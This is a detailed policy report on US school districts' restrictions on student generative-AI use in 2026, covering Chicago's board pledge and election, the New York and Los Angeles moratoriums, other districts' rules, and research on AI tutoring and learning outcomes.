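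According to Illinois Families for Public Schools' *CPS Board Candidates* (2026), the scorecard it runs with Schools Beyond Screens, signers commit the board to four actions:

- A three-year moratorium on generative AI, including a halt to the rollout of Gemini for high-school students. The district would have to write a policy with public input before any use resumed.
- A chief privacy officer who reports to the head of the district and enforces the law on student data.
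- Screen-time limits in every grade, with no one-to-one devices before third grade.
- A ban on collecting biometric data, such as face scans, fingerprints and voiceprints, except where a student's IEP or 504 plan requires it.

The moratorium would be stricter than New York's or Los Angeles's. Koumpilova reports that it would last three times as long and apply to teachers as well as students.

The biometric ban could also affect AI software. Many Chicago elementary schools use Amira, a program that listens to children read aloud and tutors them. Creswell told the board that the Federal Trade Commission treats voice recordings as biometric information, and that the district's agreement with Amira gave no details about the recordings. Even if the board exempted Amira from the moratorium because it was useful, it might still have to remove the program, or at least its recordings. The district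 defends Amira as an evidence-based supplement to its reading lessons.

#### The Gemini reversal

Chicago campaigners appear to have got one of their demands before anyone voted. In August, Google opened Gemini to students of all ages through Google Classroom. It had previously been on only for those aged 18 and over (Jiang, *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students*, 2026). Creswell warned that Chicago was about to put a chatbot on every high-school student's laptop. Mary Ann Fergus, a district spokesperson, called the group's claims "inaccurate and highly misleading" and said the district was not installing chatbots for high-school students (Axios, *School board candidates split on AI use limits*, 18 August 2026).

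The parent group says the district changed its mind. Jen Jones, one of the group's board members, complained of a "messy, confusing reversal" in testimony printed in Illinois Families for Public Schools' *Comments at the Aug. 27th Chicago Board of Education meeting* (2026). Chicago Public Schools' list of AI tools supports this account, since it named Gemini as the district's approved chatbot and described it as "set to be released for back-to-school". Fergus's statement may well have been true on the day she made it, if the district had just dropped its plan to release Gemini.

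According to the same list, the district blocks unapproved generative AI products on its network. With the Gemini rollout also cancelled, Chicago high-school students probably have little official access to a general chatbot, even without a moratorium. Unlike Los Angeles, Chicago has announced no rule to keep access limited, so the administration could restart the rollout as quietly as it stopped it.

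#### Arguments over the pledge

Creswell told Koumpilova that "the risks of AI are absolutely outweighing the benefits right now" and that children can learn everything they need with little technology. The pledge relies on a 2026 report from the Brookings Institution, a research organisation, which reached a similar judgement about AI in children's education. The group's privacy complaints are more specific to Chicago. For more than five years, Illinois has required districts to post their agreements with companies that receive student data, but Creswell said about two-thirds of the products in Chicago's database had no agreement listed. She also cited Schoolinks, a product that the district's AI guidebook does not mention, although its maker advertises built-in AI agents.

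Missing agreements are a good reason to appoint a privacy officer, and perhaps to stop buying software until the records are in order. They are a weaker reason for a three-year moratorium on generative AI, because many of the affected products are unrelated to it. Creswell's examples included the district's student information system and the companies that run college admission tests.

Critics, including some candidates and district officials, told Koumpilova that the pledge goes too far and would deny educators useful tools. Victor Henderson, a candidate for board president, refused to sign it because he thought it would limit what students learn about the technology. He told Axios that he wanted the district to move "carefully, transparently, and responsibly". This objection is stronger against Chicago's pledge than against New York's moratorium, which requires lessons about AI and lasts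 only a year. A student who entered ninth grade at the start of a three-year moratorium would be in twelfth grade when it ended.

### Who signed, and who won?

Illinois Families for Public Schools' *NY & LA limit screentime, genAI in schools* (2026) reports that 24 of the 46 candidates had signed by 4 September. The scorecard also showed 24 signers, along with one refusal and 21 candidates who had not responded. It recorded Henderson's refusal as a non-response, so at least two candidates had refused.

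New York and Los Angeles cannot have inspired the pledge, because nearly all the signatures came before 2 September. But the campaigners were quick to cite both cities. In their 4 September update, they announced both restrictions under the heading "what about Chicago?" and described Los Angeles's as the more sweeping. In August, Jones had already told the board that Los Angeles went from a resolution on screen time to a policy in two months. This is better evidence of influence than anything from Frederick County, although it shows influence only on the campaigners so far, not on decision-makers.

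Jessica Biggs, a former Chicago teacher and principal who already sat on the board, won its presidency on 3 November. The next morning, she had 48% of the vote, against 30% for Hilario Dominguez, an organiser for the Chicago Teachers Union, and 17% for Henderson (Koumpilova, 2026, *Chicago Elects Jessica Biggs, Current School Board Member and Former Principal*). Dominguez had signed the pledge on 3 August and Biggs on 7 August.

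The two leading candidates agreed on a moratorium, so voters who cared about AI had little reason to choose one over the other. The result therefore doesn't show that voters wanted a moratorium. The race was mostly about the teachers' union's power and the district's finances, and it drew millions of dollars in spending. Still, signing the pledge did not stop a candidate from winning, even one the union opposed.

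At least 10 of the 21 incoming members had signed the pledge. This count comes from matching the scorecard and Axios's report with the list of winners in Kelleher (2026), *Chicago School Board Election Results*. The ten are Biggs and the members for nine district seats, including Jason Dónes and Michilla Blaise, who had narrow leads the morning after the election. Another four winners or leaders had not responded when the group compiled its scorecard. The remaining seven seats could include at most six more signers, because the group had counted only 24 in all. The total by early September was therefore between 10 and 16, though later signatures could raise it.

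Focal News' *Biggs Won Broadly for School Board President* (2026) reported on 18 November that union-endorsed candidates had won 10 of the 20 district seats, with one race still too close to call. Most union-backed candidates had signed the pledge by August, according to Axios. A majority is 11, so the pledge needs only one vote beyond those ten, and it may well have that already. Biggs's signature matters because it makes the pledge harder to dismiss as the union's project.

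However, signing the pledge does not reliably predict how a board member will vote. By 4 September, 13 of the outgoing board's 21 members had signed. The parent group pointed out that they could act without waiting for the new board, but three months later the district still had no moratorium. Some signers may have seen the pledge as a promise for the next term, and the board was also dealing with a budget crisis. It is unclear whether the incoming board will have more signers than the outgoing one. Two incumbent signers, Ed Bannon and Jitu Brown, lost to candidates who had not responded.

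### What was Chicago's policy in December?

Chicago's administration is writing an AI policy without first imposing a moratorium. At a committee meeting on 3 December, Karen Zaccor, a board member who had signed the pledge, asked for an update. Kelleher's account of the meeting does not mention a moratorium. The district said it was working with the Council of the Great City Schools, an association of large urban districts, to develop a policy and bring it to the board. It was also about to test a filter to remove AI Overviews from students' Google searches.

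This reverses the order in the pledge, which calls for the district to stop using generative AI before writing its rules. The order could decide the outcome, because if staff present a finished policy that allows approved tools, members who signed will have to reject months of work or explain why the policy is good enough. Working through a national association could also bring Chicago's rules closer to those of other large districts, most of which have so far preferred cautious guidance.

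The new board's term begins on 15 January 2027, according to the Chicago Board of Education's *News and announcements*. Biggs will then have more power than the current president, who votes only to break ties. She will be a full voting member and set the board's agenda, according to Chalkbeat's *Chicago school board election results are coming in* (2026).

Biggs has given little sign that AI will be her top priority. Her priorities in WTTW News' *Meet the 21 Members of Chicago’s First-Ever Fully Elected Board of Education* (2026) are a multi-year financial plan and explicit goals for reading and mathematics through second grade, with public progress reports every quarter. The reading goal could conflict with the pledge if principals tell her that Amira is helping young children read.

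A moratorium should need only 11 votes, as most board decisions do. Approving the privacy officer may be harder. Creswell said the post was the only part of the pledge that needs a new budget line, and Kelleher reports that amending this year's budget takes a two-thirds majority, or 14 votes. The board could instead put the post in next year's budget. The district is also short of money, and on 4 December Kelleher expected it to send layoff notices because $150 million in hoped-for state funding had not arrived.

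The board could also adopt a smaller moratorium, either for students only or for one year. A students-only version would address the complaint about useful tools and bring Chicago into line with New York and Los Angeles. A one-year version starting in January would run past the reviews due in both cities, so the board could see their results before deciding whether to extend it.

Either version could count as a comparable restriction. Chicago has roughly 300,000 students, so a moratorium in every grade would raise the share of American public-school students under such restrictions from about 2.1% to 2.7%. That increase would be more than six times as large as Frederick County's.

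## Which districts still let students use AI, and why?

Most of the largest US districts still let students use generative AI, under rules that loosen as children get older and leave many decisions to teachers. In the interview by Hendrix and colleagues, Mills Rodrigo said that students can usually use AI only under adult monitoring until about sixth grade, and can then use approved tools in class on their own. Most of these rules predate the New York City and Los Angeles moratoriums of 2 September 2026, so they are better evidence of what districts wanted beforehand than of how they responded.

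### What large districts allow

Miami-Dade County, which rivals Chicago as the country's third-largest district, offers Google's Gemini to all its high-school students. WLRN's *How Miami schools are leading 100,000 students into the AI future* (2025) describes an eleventh-grade class that told the chatbot to answer as President Kennedy and compared its answers with speeches they had studied. The students found the imitation "awkward" but credible. In February, Miami-Dade County Public Schools (2026) announced that high-school students could also use Gemini to take free practice exams for the SAT college admission test.

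Miami-Dade has been slower to set rules for AI than to adopt AI software. In *Developing Districtwide Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Schools*, board member Roberto Alonso (2025) proposed districtwide guidance, and the board approved the proposal that August. The guidance was to include a tiered framework showing how much AI, if any, students could use on an assignment, according to WLRN's *AI in schools* (2025). A year later, Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *In the US, Caution Rules on AI Ahead of K-12 School Year*, found no sign that the district had published it.

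Houston sets its main limit by age. Its 2024 guidebook lets students under 14 use approved tools for classroom assignments under staff supervision. Older students can use approved tools with parental consent and their teacher's permission. Through a partnership with OpenAI, the district also gives students and teachers an education version of ChatGPT. It has turned nine campuses into schools meant to prepare students for an "AI-enabled world", and as many as 100 Houston schools may adopt that model by July 2031.

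Two large Florida districts adopted AI policies earlier in 2026. Orange County, which includes Orlando and has over 200,000 students, lets students use AI on submitted work only with a teacher's permission. In Palm Beach County, teachers can prohibit or limit AI on any assignment (Washington, 2026, *Palm Beach County schools adopt limits for artificial intelligence use*). The table also includes two of Orange County's neighbours, whose rules appear in ClickOrlando's comparison of nine districts, *AI in Central Florida classrooms* (2026).

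| District | What students may use | Age or grade | Main condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miami-Dade, Florida | Gemini | High school | No published framework for assignments by August 2026 | Partnership with Google, 2025 |
| Houston, Texas | Approved tools, including a version of ChatGPT | Under 14 with supervision; wider use from 14 | From 14, consent of parent and teacher | District guidebook, 2024 |
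| Orange County, Florida | Approved platforms | Unclear | Teacher's documented permission | Board vote, 28 July 2026 |
| Palm Beach County, Florida | AI, except on standardised tests | Unclear | Teacher can prohibit or limit use | Board vote, 15 April 2026 |
| Seminole County, Florida | Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot Chat | Unclear; pilots began in grade 4 | Teacher's explicit permission | Policy revision, 20 January 2026 |
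| Osceola County, Florida | Copilot Chat and other approved tools | From 13 for Copilot Chat | Teacher's authorisation; student must acknowledge use | Policy of December 2023, revised August 2024 |

Some districts that tightened their rules over the summer still let students use AI in some cases. Secondary students can use generative AI after Fairfax County's July vote, and San Diego still allows approved apps.

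### Have any districts refused to follow?

All of the decisions in the table came before New York and Los Angeles acted, so none of them is an explicit refusal to follow the two cities. An explicit refusal would be a board voting down a moratorium or a superintendent announcing that the district won't copy either city. Miami-Dade appears to have made no public statement about the moratoriums.

Orange County had not changed its AI policy as of 6 November, when WFTV's *Educators face pushback over classroom AI use as grades drop* (2026) reported that students there still needed a teacher's approval to use AI. Seminole County had authorised Gemini and Copilot Chat, according to the same report. The two districts may be content with their rules, or they may be waiting for the state. On 16 September, Florida's Board of Education voted to require every district to add AI rules to its internet safety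 policy, according to WLRN's *Florida approves statewide AI rules for K-12 schools and colleges* (2026). The deadline is 1 July 2027, so a Florida board has little reason to rewrite its policy twice in one school year.

Arizona's education department gave the clearest statement of support for student AI use. Its spokesman, Doug Nick, told the Phoenix television station ABC15, "We support the use of AI," and cited its value for tutoring and in the classroom. The statement doesn't bind the state's districts, which largely set their own AI policies. The state superintendent was also about to leave office.

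Some Arizona districts have relaxed strict AI rules after finding a tool that suited their students, while others started with loose rules and tightened them, according to Michelle Watt, who directs the Arizona AI Alliance at Northern Arizona University. Parents also disagreed. Andrea, a mother, thought AI would take away children's chances to think for themselves. Tim, another parent, said "maybe ban isn't the right word" and preferred careful use.

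A district can keep using AI without much enthusiasm for it. Sumner County, Tennessee, started testing AI because middle-school reading scores had stopped rising, superintendent Scott Langford told Education Week. The district wanted to know whether software could give students immediate feedback and show teachers where students were struggling. Langford said that most products on the market "don't really do much" to change anything for students. *Schools are experimenting with AI with little evidence or policy* (Gaines, 2026) reported in late September that chatbots were giving students feedback in some districts despite very limited research on whether AI helps them.

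### The usual alternatives to a moratorium

Districts that allow student AI use tend to rely on the same few controls, partly because some of them hired the same adviser, AI for Education. The New York company has helped write guidelines for more than 40 districts, including Houston, Chicago and Charleston County, South Carolina.

The first control is usually a list of approved tools, which mainly protects students' data. District staff check each product's privacy and security, and students may use only products that pass. Osceola County requires AI vendors to comply with federal privacy law, run closed systems and give parents access. Its list includes the tutoring program Khanmigo and chatbots built into science and social studies materials.

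Districts also limit approved tools by age or grade. The minimum age is 14 in Houston and 13 in Osceola for Copilot Chat, while Flagler County, on Florida's east coast, allows Gemini and several other tools from sixth grade. Google opened Gemini to all ages in August, so districts must now set any age limit for it themselves. Jiang found schools struggling to decide whether to permit it. At Plymouth High School in Ohio, a social studies class used Gemini for the first time on 28 August, and a teacher showed students how to write useful prompts.

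Florida requires parents to opt in before their children use AI tools directly, so a child whose parents never return the form can't use them. Under an opt-out, that child could use them unless a parent objected. The rule, in the Florida Department of Education's *Internet Safety Policy*, also requires districts to offer children without consent a comparable alternative without AI. This protects families who say no, but a teacher may have to prepare two versions of the same lesson. The rule will apply to Miami-Dade, Broward, Hillsborough, Orange and Palm Beach, all among the country's largest districts.

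Some districts supervise students' AI use with software that lets a teacher see what each student is doing. Lake County, near Orlando, tested a program called MagicStudent in career and technical classes. The teacher sets up a "room" with a few tools, such as one that gives feedback on a student's writing using the teacher's own grading criteria. The teacher can follow all the activity and gets alerts about inappropriate use. This is much closer supervision than Frederick County, Maryland, had with Gemini, which teachers could not turn off.

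Assignment-level rules set when students may use AI for a particular piece of work. The default matters a lot because many teachers will never set a rule. Palm Beach seems to allow AI unless the teacher forbids it, while Orange County requires the teacher's permission. Nearby Brevard County treats unapproved use as plagiarism.

Most of these controls come with AI literacy lessons. Chicago has built them into its curriculum for all grades. Charleston wants students to ask whether a tool is safe, ethical and effective before they use it. It is training teachers first and may give students its main AI program later. Amanda Bickerstaff, who runs AI for Education, told Mills Rodrigo that literacy and guardrails each fail without the other. Districts can also teach AI literacy during a moratorium, as New York does with its compulsory modules for high-school students.

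### Orange County's policy, step by step

Suppose a tenth-grade history teacher in Orange County, Florida, sets an essay. Under the policy that ClickOrlando describes, it would go roughly like this:

1. The teacher decides whether students may use AI. If the teacher does nothing, they may not use it to brainstorm, outline, draft, revise or edit the essay.
2. A teacher who allows AI has to document the permission and post it somewhere easy to find, such as the syllabus, so that everyone can refer to it in a dispute.
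3. Students may then use a platform that the district has approved. They must disclose the use and check that the output is accurate.
4. When students search the internet, they may use AI only to find actual primary or secondary sources. An AI summary could presumably lead a student to a historical letter but could not stand in for reading it.
5. If the teacher suspects cheating, the result of an AI detector is not enough for punishment. The teacher must also check in another way, for example by looking at the document's edit history, comparing the essay with the student's earlier writing or talking to the student.
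6. A human being decides the final grade.

An Orange County student whose teachers never give permission can do very little with AI at school, much like a New York high-school student outside the pilots. But an Orange County teacher can allow AI for any assignment without applying for one of a limited number of pilot places.

It also makes the rules depend on which teacher a student has, a complaint that helped defeat New York's draft guidance in March. Teachers told Mills Rodrigo that it was hard when students came from a class that allowed every chatbot into one that didn't. Orange County's posted permissions should reduce the confusion, but students may still face six different rules in a day. The ban on brainstorming with AI will also be hard to enforce, since an edit history can reveal a pasted paragraph but not a chatbot conversation on a student's phone.

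### How many students use AI, and with what guidance?

Seven in ten teenagers use AI for schoolwork, according to a recent Common Sense Media survey that Mills Rodrigo cites. Only 44% reported receiving guidance on when to use it for coursework, and fewer than a third had discussed in class what AI is and how it works. If the first two figures cover the same group, at least 26% of teenagers use AI for schoolwork without such guidance.

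Teachers often lack guidance as well. In a 2026 Gallup poll, 18% said they had received formal guidance from school administrators on how to use AI tools. In a 2025 survey, 60% of educators called their district's policies unclear. Neither figure measures how many districts have policies, since a district can have one that few of its teachers have read.

Training is also patchy. In testimony to the US Senate's education committee, Mote cited a survey by Carnegie Learning, which sells mathematics software. It found that 57% of schools and districts provided no training on using AI tools safely or monitoring them. Education-technology experts told senators in June that districts lacked the federal resources to do this well, Merod (2026) reported in *A summer of AI bans in schools*.

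### The case against restriction

#### Unequal access at home

Jean-Claude Brizard of Digital Promise told Klein that New York's policy would hurt poor children most. He argued that children in middle- and upper-income families will have the technology and learn to use it anyway, so those who depend on school for it will miss out. Miami-Dade's superintendent, Jose Dotres, similarly said the free SAT practice was meant to help students succeed "regardless of their zip code".

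If seven in ten teenagers already use AI for schoolwork, basic access can't be limited to the rich. Brizard's argument is stronger in Los Angeles, where the web filter applies to the district's devices and accounts even off campus. A student whose only computer is a school Chromebook loses AI at home too, while a classmate with a family laptop can still use it.

The argument is also stronger for specialised software than for chatbots, because many families can get a free chatbot but few could replace a program that helps a teacher notice that a child is falling behind. *Will Kids Pay the Price for AI Panic?*, an October 2026 opinion article by Casap, warns that blanket bans could take early reading help away from children. Casap's example is New Mexico, which has been under a court order since 2018 to improve education for its most underserved students. In 2025 the state turned to Amira,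 an AI reading program that New York's moratorium affects.

Supporters of restriction doubt that more AI is an advantage. New York City Public Schools warns that generative AI can make it easier for students to skip thinking they need to do themselves. If so, equal access would only expose students more equally to that harm. Which side is right depends mostly on what research shows about learning, and the answer could differ between a reading program and a chatbot.

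#### Preparation for work

Luke Clamp, Charleston's deputy superintendent, said his district "did not want to be behind the eight ball" on AI. The district believes AI will transform workplaces and that students who don't learn to use it will fall behind. Some industry and nonprofit leaders told Government Technology that rules on privacy and cheating do too little to prepare students for a radically different labour market.

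New York's chancellor, Kamar Samuels, accepts part of this argument. He said the city needed to prepare older students "carefully and deliberately" for a world with AI, which is why it kept AI in career courses and the high-school pilots. The argument is fairly weak for younger children, because a sixth-grader in 2026 will finish high school in 2033 and will probably never use today's chatbots at work. It is stronger for a twelfth-grader in Los Angeles, since the moratorium covers that student's entire last year of school. But even that student can learn much of what employers want without AI, including enough about a subject to notice when an AI answer is wrong.

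#### Loss of supervised use

LeeAnn Lindsey, who directs education technology at a Northern Arizona University institute, told ABC15 that students under a ban will turn to "underground AI use", on their own and "with no guidance whatsoever". She is surely right that many will keep using it, because neither New York City nor Los Angeles can control a student's own phone.

The Common Sense Media figures come from a period when few districts had bans, so most students seem to get little guidance even where AI is allowed. Lindsey's argument against a ban is therefore stronger in a district that was supervising students well than in one that had provided a chatbot without supervision.

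Supporters of a pause can reply that it gives districts time to prepare. Brookings' *3 reasons why going slow to go fast is the right approach*, a September 2026 commentary, draws on a district leader who introduced AI slowly at first in order to move faster later. This is a good reason for a moratorium if the district spends the year training teachers, but a poor one if it spends the year in committee meetings and students return to the same unsupervised chatbots.

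If Lindsey's prediction is right, surveys should show that students in New York and Los Angeles use AI for homework about as much as they did before the restrictions, but know less about what their teachers consider acceptable.

#### Students with disabilities and English learners

AI can read text aloud, take dictation and translate, which matters most to students who can't otherwise follow a lesson. Brevard County's policy lists translation and accessibility among the uses a teacher may permit. Valle (2025) says in *Miami-Dade County Public Schools uses Gemini for Education* that Gemini gives English learners translations and definitions as they work. Valle works for Google, which supplies the product, and offers no measurements.

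The usual reply is to write an exception, as New York did for both groups. In principle, this works well for students with disabilities, because federal law protects the technology in their plans. An exception helps less if the student has no plan yet, or if a teacher happens to find that a general chatbot helps and then has to get it approved.

English learners have weaker protection because most have no individual plan that names a tool. As of September, Los Angeles had announced no exception for them, so a teenager there who relied on a chatbot to explain an English text may have lost that help on school devices.

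## Does research on learning support a restriction?

Research gives districts a good reason to stop students from using ordinary chatbots to do their practice for them, but a much weaker reason to remove supervised tutoring software. Researchers have barely studied generative AI with children under about ten, who probably make up most of the students covered by New York City's moratorium.

### What Stanford's reviews found

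*Research on AI Tutoring* summarised the evidence on AI tutors in August 2026, shortly before the two moratoriums. The National Student Support Accelerator, a Stanford group that studies tutoring, wrote the review with the university's AI Hub for Education. The review found strong support for human tutoring in more than 60 studies. Among AI tools, those that coach the human tutor had the best results.

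Students often ignored AI tutors they were meant to use alone. In two randomized trials, 40% to 47% of students never used the software, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week, according to *Schools Ban AI For Students While Teachers Get It Free*, a commentary on the moratoriums. Adding a human helper raised use but not achievement. Chris Agnew, who directs the AI Hub, said in *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* that people hear "AI tutor" and picture a child talking to a chatbot, but the term covers products with very different evidence behind them.

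The AI Hub also reviews research on AI in education more widely. Walker, Fesler and colleagues updated that review in November and counted 52 papers with strong evidence of cause and effect, up from 20 in March. Of these, 42 concern AI that students use themselves, but only five of those cover studies in American schools. Most of the new studies tested university students. Google.org, Google's charity, helps fund the AI Hub, but the review's findings on AI are mixed. The researchers conclude that AI helps more when students use it to understand material than when it produces their work, and that neither use improves learning consistently.

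### How practice can improve while learning falls

When students take a test with a chatbot open, their scores reflect the chatbot's help as well as their own ability. A later test without the chatbot measures what they have learned, and scores on it can move in the opposite direction from scores on the first test.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, showed this in a randomized trial at a large Turkish high school. Nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11 took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some practised with an ordinary chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4. Others used a tutoring version that gave hints based on teachers' guidance and withheld the answers. A comparison group had no AI.

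KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results relative to the comparison group. Students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly but scored 17% worse on the test. Students with the tutoring version solved 127% more problems and did no better or worse on the test. Suppose that students without AI solve 20 practice problems and then average 60 points on the test. The other groups would do roughly this:

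| Group | Practice problems solved | Test score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 | 60 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 30 | 50 |
| Tutoring version | 45 | 60 |

Each time a student copies an answer from the chatbot, their practice score rises, but they lose a chance to work out the method. After six hours of this, the student has a good practice record but less skill than a classmate who struggled through fewer problems. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would think the chatbot was working well. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, said students had used GPT-4 as a "crutch".

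This is an example of cognitive offloading, handing mental work to something outside your head. People do it whenever they write a shopping list or use a calculator. It does little harm if the work isn't what they are trying to learn. A calculator may help a physics student concentrate on the physics, but a child who uses one to avoid learning multiplication doesn't learn what the lesson is meant to teach. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) connects the risk to "desirable difficulties", psychologists' term for challenges that make practice feel harder but help people remember more later. New York's Chancellor Samuels made roughly the same argument when he said no chatbot could replace a child's "productive struggle".

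Students are poor judges of how much they learn with AI. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who used AI in the Turkish trial overestimated how much they had learned. In a trial in England described by Walker and colleagues, 344 students aged 14 and 15 preferred using a chatbot to taking notes, but they understood and remembered less when they used only the chatbot.

#### Essays and homework

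In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), an essay-writing study by Kosmyna and colleagues, 55 university students and staff wrote with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools. Walker and colleagues report that 83% of the ChatGPT group could not quote from their own essay, compared with 11% of the others. If the three groups were about equal in size, 83% is 15 out of 18 people. The result suggests that people pay little attention to sentences they did not compose. But failing to recall a sentence does not show a failure to learn to write, so this small study of adults is weak evidence for a rule about schoolchildren.

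In a much larger study of students' ordinary homework, Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) analysed 3.2 million interactions with ALEKS, a mathematics program, by students from fifth grade to university. They compared text problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which are harder to enter. After ChatGPT's release, older students spent less time on the text problems when unsupervised. On supervised tests, their odds of answering such problems correctly fell by about 25% relative to the graph problems. The researchers could not see who had used AI, so another change affecting only text problems could explain the pattern. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if the Turkish result also held for ordinary homework.

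Some studies of ordinary chatbots had better results. Contractor and Reyes (2026) asked 211 American undergraduates to learn an unfamiliar technical topic, and those with generative AI knew more both immediately and a week later. The gains lasted better among students who mainly asked for explanations than among those who had AI draft their essays, though students chose how to use it. In another trial with college students, immediate answers with explanations worked better than hints. So giving answers is not always harmful, at least for adults who want to understand them.

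### Trials with children under 14

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested an AI tutor for two school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. In each school, the study randomly assigned one or two of grades 6 to 8 to daily remedial math sessions on Khan Academy, a practice website, with its AI tutor Khanmigo. Khanmigo asks guiding questions and withholds answers. The other grades kept their usual remedial lessons, which often included other software without AI.

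Students in the grades with Khanmigo gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations in a school year, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd or 53rd. Khan Academy practice without AI appears to produce similar gains per hour, so the practice, rather than the AI, may explain the whole improvement.

Students' limited use of the AI may explain why it added so little. The median student sent Khanmigo nothing on two-thirds of practice days, and only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Khan Academy set the chat window to open by default in January 2026, but this made no detectable difference. It later redesigned Khanmigo to take part throughout practice, so the trial can't establish how the current version performs.

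*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tested the AI more directly by comparing the same mathematics software with and without the AI tutor. More than 6,000 middle-school students in the same district used the software for one class period in March 2026 and took a test about a week later. Some students also had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. Among these students, those with the tutor scored about three percentage points higher on a question from the first exercise they practised. The difference was only marginally significant, and the AI did not improve results on the test as a whole. Philip Oreopoulos told FutureEd that there were "at least some hints that it has some positive value".

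Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a larger benefit from a randomized trial in Sierra Leone with 1,763 students aged 13 or older in grades 7 and 8. For eight weeks, teachers were to build half of their mathematics lessons around Guided Learning, a Gemini feature that coaches students through a topic. Students worked in pairs, then discussed the lesson as a class. They gained 0.258 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to the 60th percentile, but the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly double that. Students who were already good at mathematics gained the most.

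An outside company wrote and ran the tests, which lessens the worry about Google assessing its own product. A bigger problem for American districts is that the trial compared a new kind of lesson with standard teaching, in a country short of qualified teachers. The pair work and discussion may have helped as much as Gemini did. An earlier trial in Ghana has a similar weakness. Students there gained about 0.36 standard deviations with a mathematics tutor called Rori, but *Effective and Scalable Math Support* (2024) says they used it in study hall while the comparison group continued its regular lessons. Some of the gain may have come from extra practice.

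The best results for reading and writing come from Coursemojo, a program that questions sixth-graders about class texts and gives them feedback. Walker and colleagues report that students who used it scored higher on state tests in two American studies with about 4,800 students in total. Neither study assigned students at random, so differences between the schools that used Coursemojo and those that didn't could explain part of the advantage. One of the studies also found no significant difference on a second reading test.

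### Do the studies match what the districts restricted?

In the Turkish trial, an ordinary chatbot did harm but the tutoring version did not. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google and the mathematics platform Eedi, describes a British trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15. A human tutor checked each message the AI wrote before the student saw it. Students in these sessions did at least as well as those with a human tutor alone. A district therefore can't use the finding against ordinary chatbots as evidence that supervised tutoring products do harm.

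| Study | Students | Tool | Length of use | Result on later test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Grades 9–11, Turkey | Ordinary chatbot | Four sessions | 17% worse than no AI |
| Bastani and colleagues | Grades 9–11, Turkey | Tutoring version | Four sessions | Same as no AI |
| *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* | Ages 13–15, UK | AI tutor with human checks | Seven weeks | At least as good as human tutors |
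| Oreopoulos and Low | Grades 6–8, Tennessee | Khanmigo | Two school years | Small gain, similar to software without AI |
| Oreopoulos and colleagues | Grades 6–8, Tennessee | AI tutor in practice software | One class period | Marginal gain on one practised exercise |
| Google and Fab AI | Grades 7–8, Sierra Leone | Gemini Guided Learning | Eight weeks | Moderate gain |

Los Angeles's moratorium fits the evidence of harm better than New York's because it covers teenagers about as old as those Bastani and colleagues studied. But it also blocks the kind of AI tutors that did no harm in the trials.

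New York's moratorium covers mostly younger children, about whom researchers know least. Walker and colleagues list no study of student-facing AI with children below fifth grade, so the evidence doesn't cover eight of the twelve grade levels under the moratorium, from the classes for two-year-olds to fourth grade. The closest study that Oreopoulos and Low describe involved an adaptive reading program in American elementary schools. Children used it for only minutes a week even when they had time set aside for it, and human encouragement raised use without raising achievement.

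Judging by the Tennessee evidence, New York's method seems to do fairly little harm to learning in middle schools. When the city switches off only a product's AI, students can still practise mathematics on a computer, so they lose little if practice produced nearly all of Khanmigo's benefit. They would lose more if the AI could not be switched off and the city had to remove a whole program that was helping them.

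Neither moratorium can do much about the offloading in homework that Rismanchian and colleagues appear to have found. Reducing it would take a different change, such as moving more graded work into the classroom.

Teachers' use of AI, which both districts still allow, may also harm learning. In a trial in Turkey with 193 teachers and 2,816 students in grades 5 to 12, Sungu and colleagues (2026) gave some teachers a chatbot for planning and other work. Teachers mostly used it to generate materials, which they accepted with few changes. Their students became less motivated and less confident, although nobody had told them about the AI. Average exam scores didn't change, but scores fell among students of lower-performing teachers. But in a trial in England, teachers with ChatGPT saved about 25 minutes of preparation a week with no detectable loss of quality. Neither result justifies banning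 teachers from using AI, but a district worried about learning should monitor their use too.

### Which research did the districts cite?

Mayor Mamdani cited a lack of research, saying he had "yet to see a study" showing that AI benefits elementary or middle-school students, apart from work sponsored by companies that stand to profit, according to the NYC Mayor's Office transcript. He was nearly right. The Google trial falls under his exception, and the Khanmigo gains may have had nothing to do with AI. The comparison by Oreopoulos and colleagues, dated two weeks before his announcement, is a possible counterexample because no AI company is among its listed funders, but one marginal result is weak evidence against his claim.

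Almost no studies show harm at those ages either. Researchers have tested so few young children that we can't infer much about how AI affects them from the lack of proven benefit.

New York City Public Schools lists two sources for families on its policy page: the Brookings report that Chicago's campaigners also use, and a policy statement from the American Academy of Pediatrics. The district says generative AI in the younger grades can interfere with human interaction and hands-on learning, but cites no trial showing this. In Dale's report, Los Angeles officials gave a more general reason. Pia Sadaqatmal, the chief academic officer, called AI "an emerging technology" and said the district wanted to keep teaching and learning at the centre of its decision. Neither Dale nor K-12 Dive mentions a study the Los Angeles district relied on.

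### Should districts wait for evidence or test the tools?

Jabari Brisport, a state senator and former mathematics teacher, argued for acting early at New York's announcement. He said that the state had more than a decade of research on the harms of phones and social media before it banned phones in schools, and that he was glad the city was "not waiting a decade again". Arguably, a company should have to show that its product works before six-year-olds use it. Some harms could also take years to appear, and by then the children affected would be past the age when they normally learn to read.

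Waiting makes most sense if students lose little by it. Young children probably would lose little, since researchers have found no substantial benefit of AI for them, and schools can pay for human tutors to help struggling readers. The main obstacle to tutoring is its price. Oreopoulos and Low estimate that intensive tutoring often costs several thousand dollars per student a year, against about $15 for Khanmigo. A cheap tool would therefore be worth finding even if its effect were modest.

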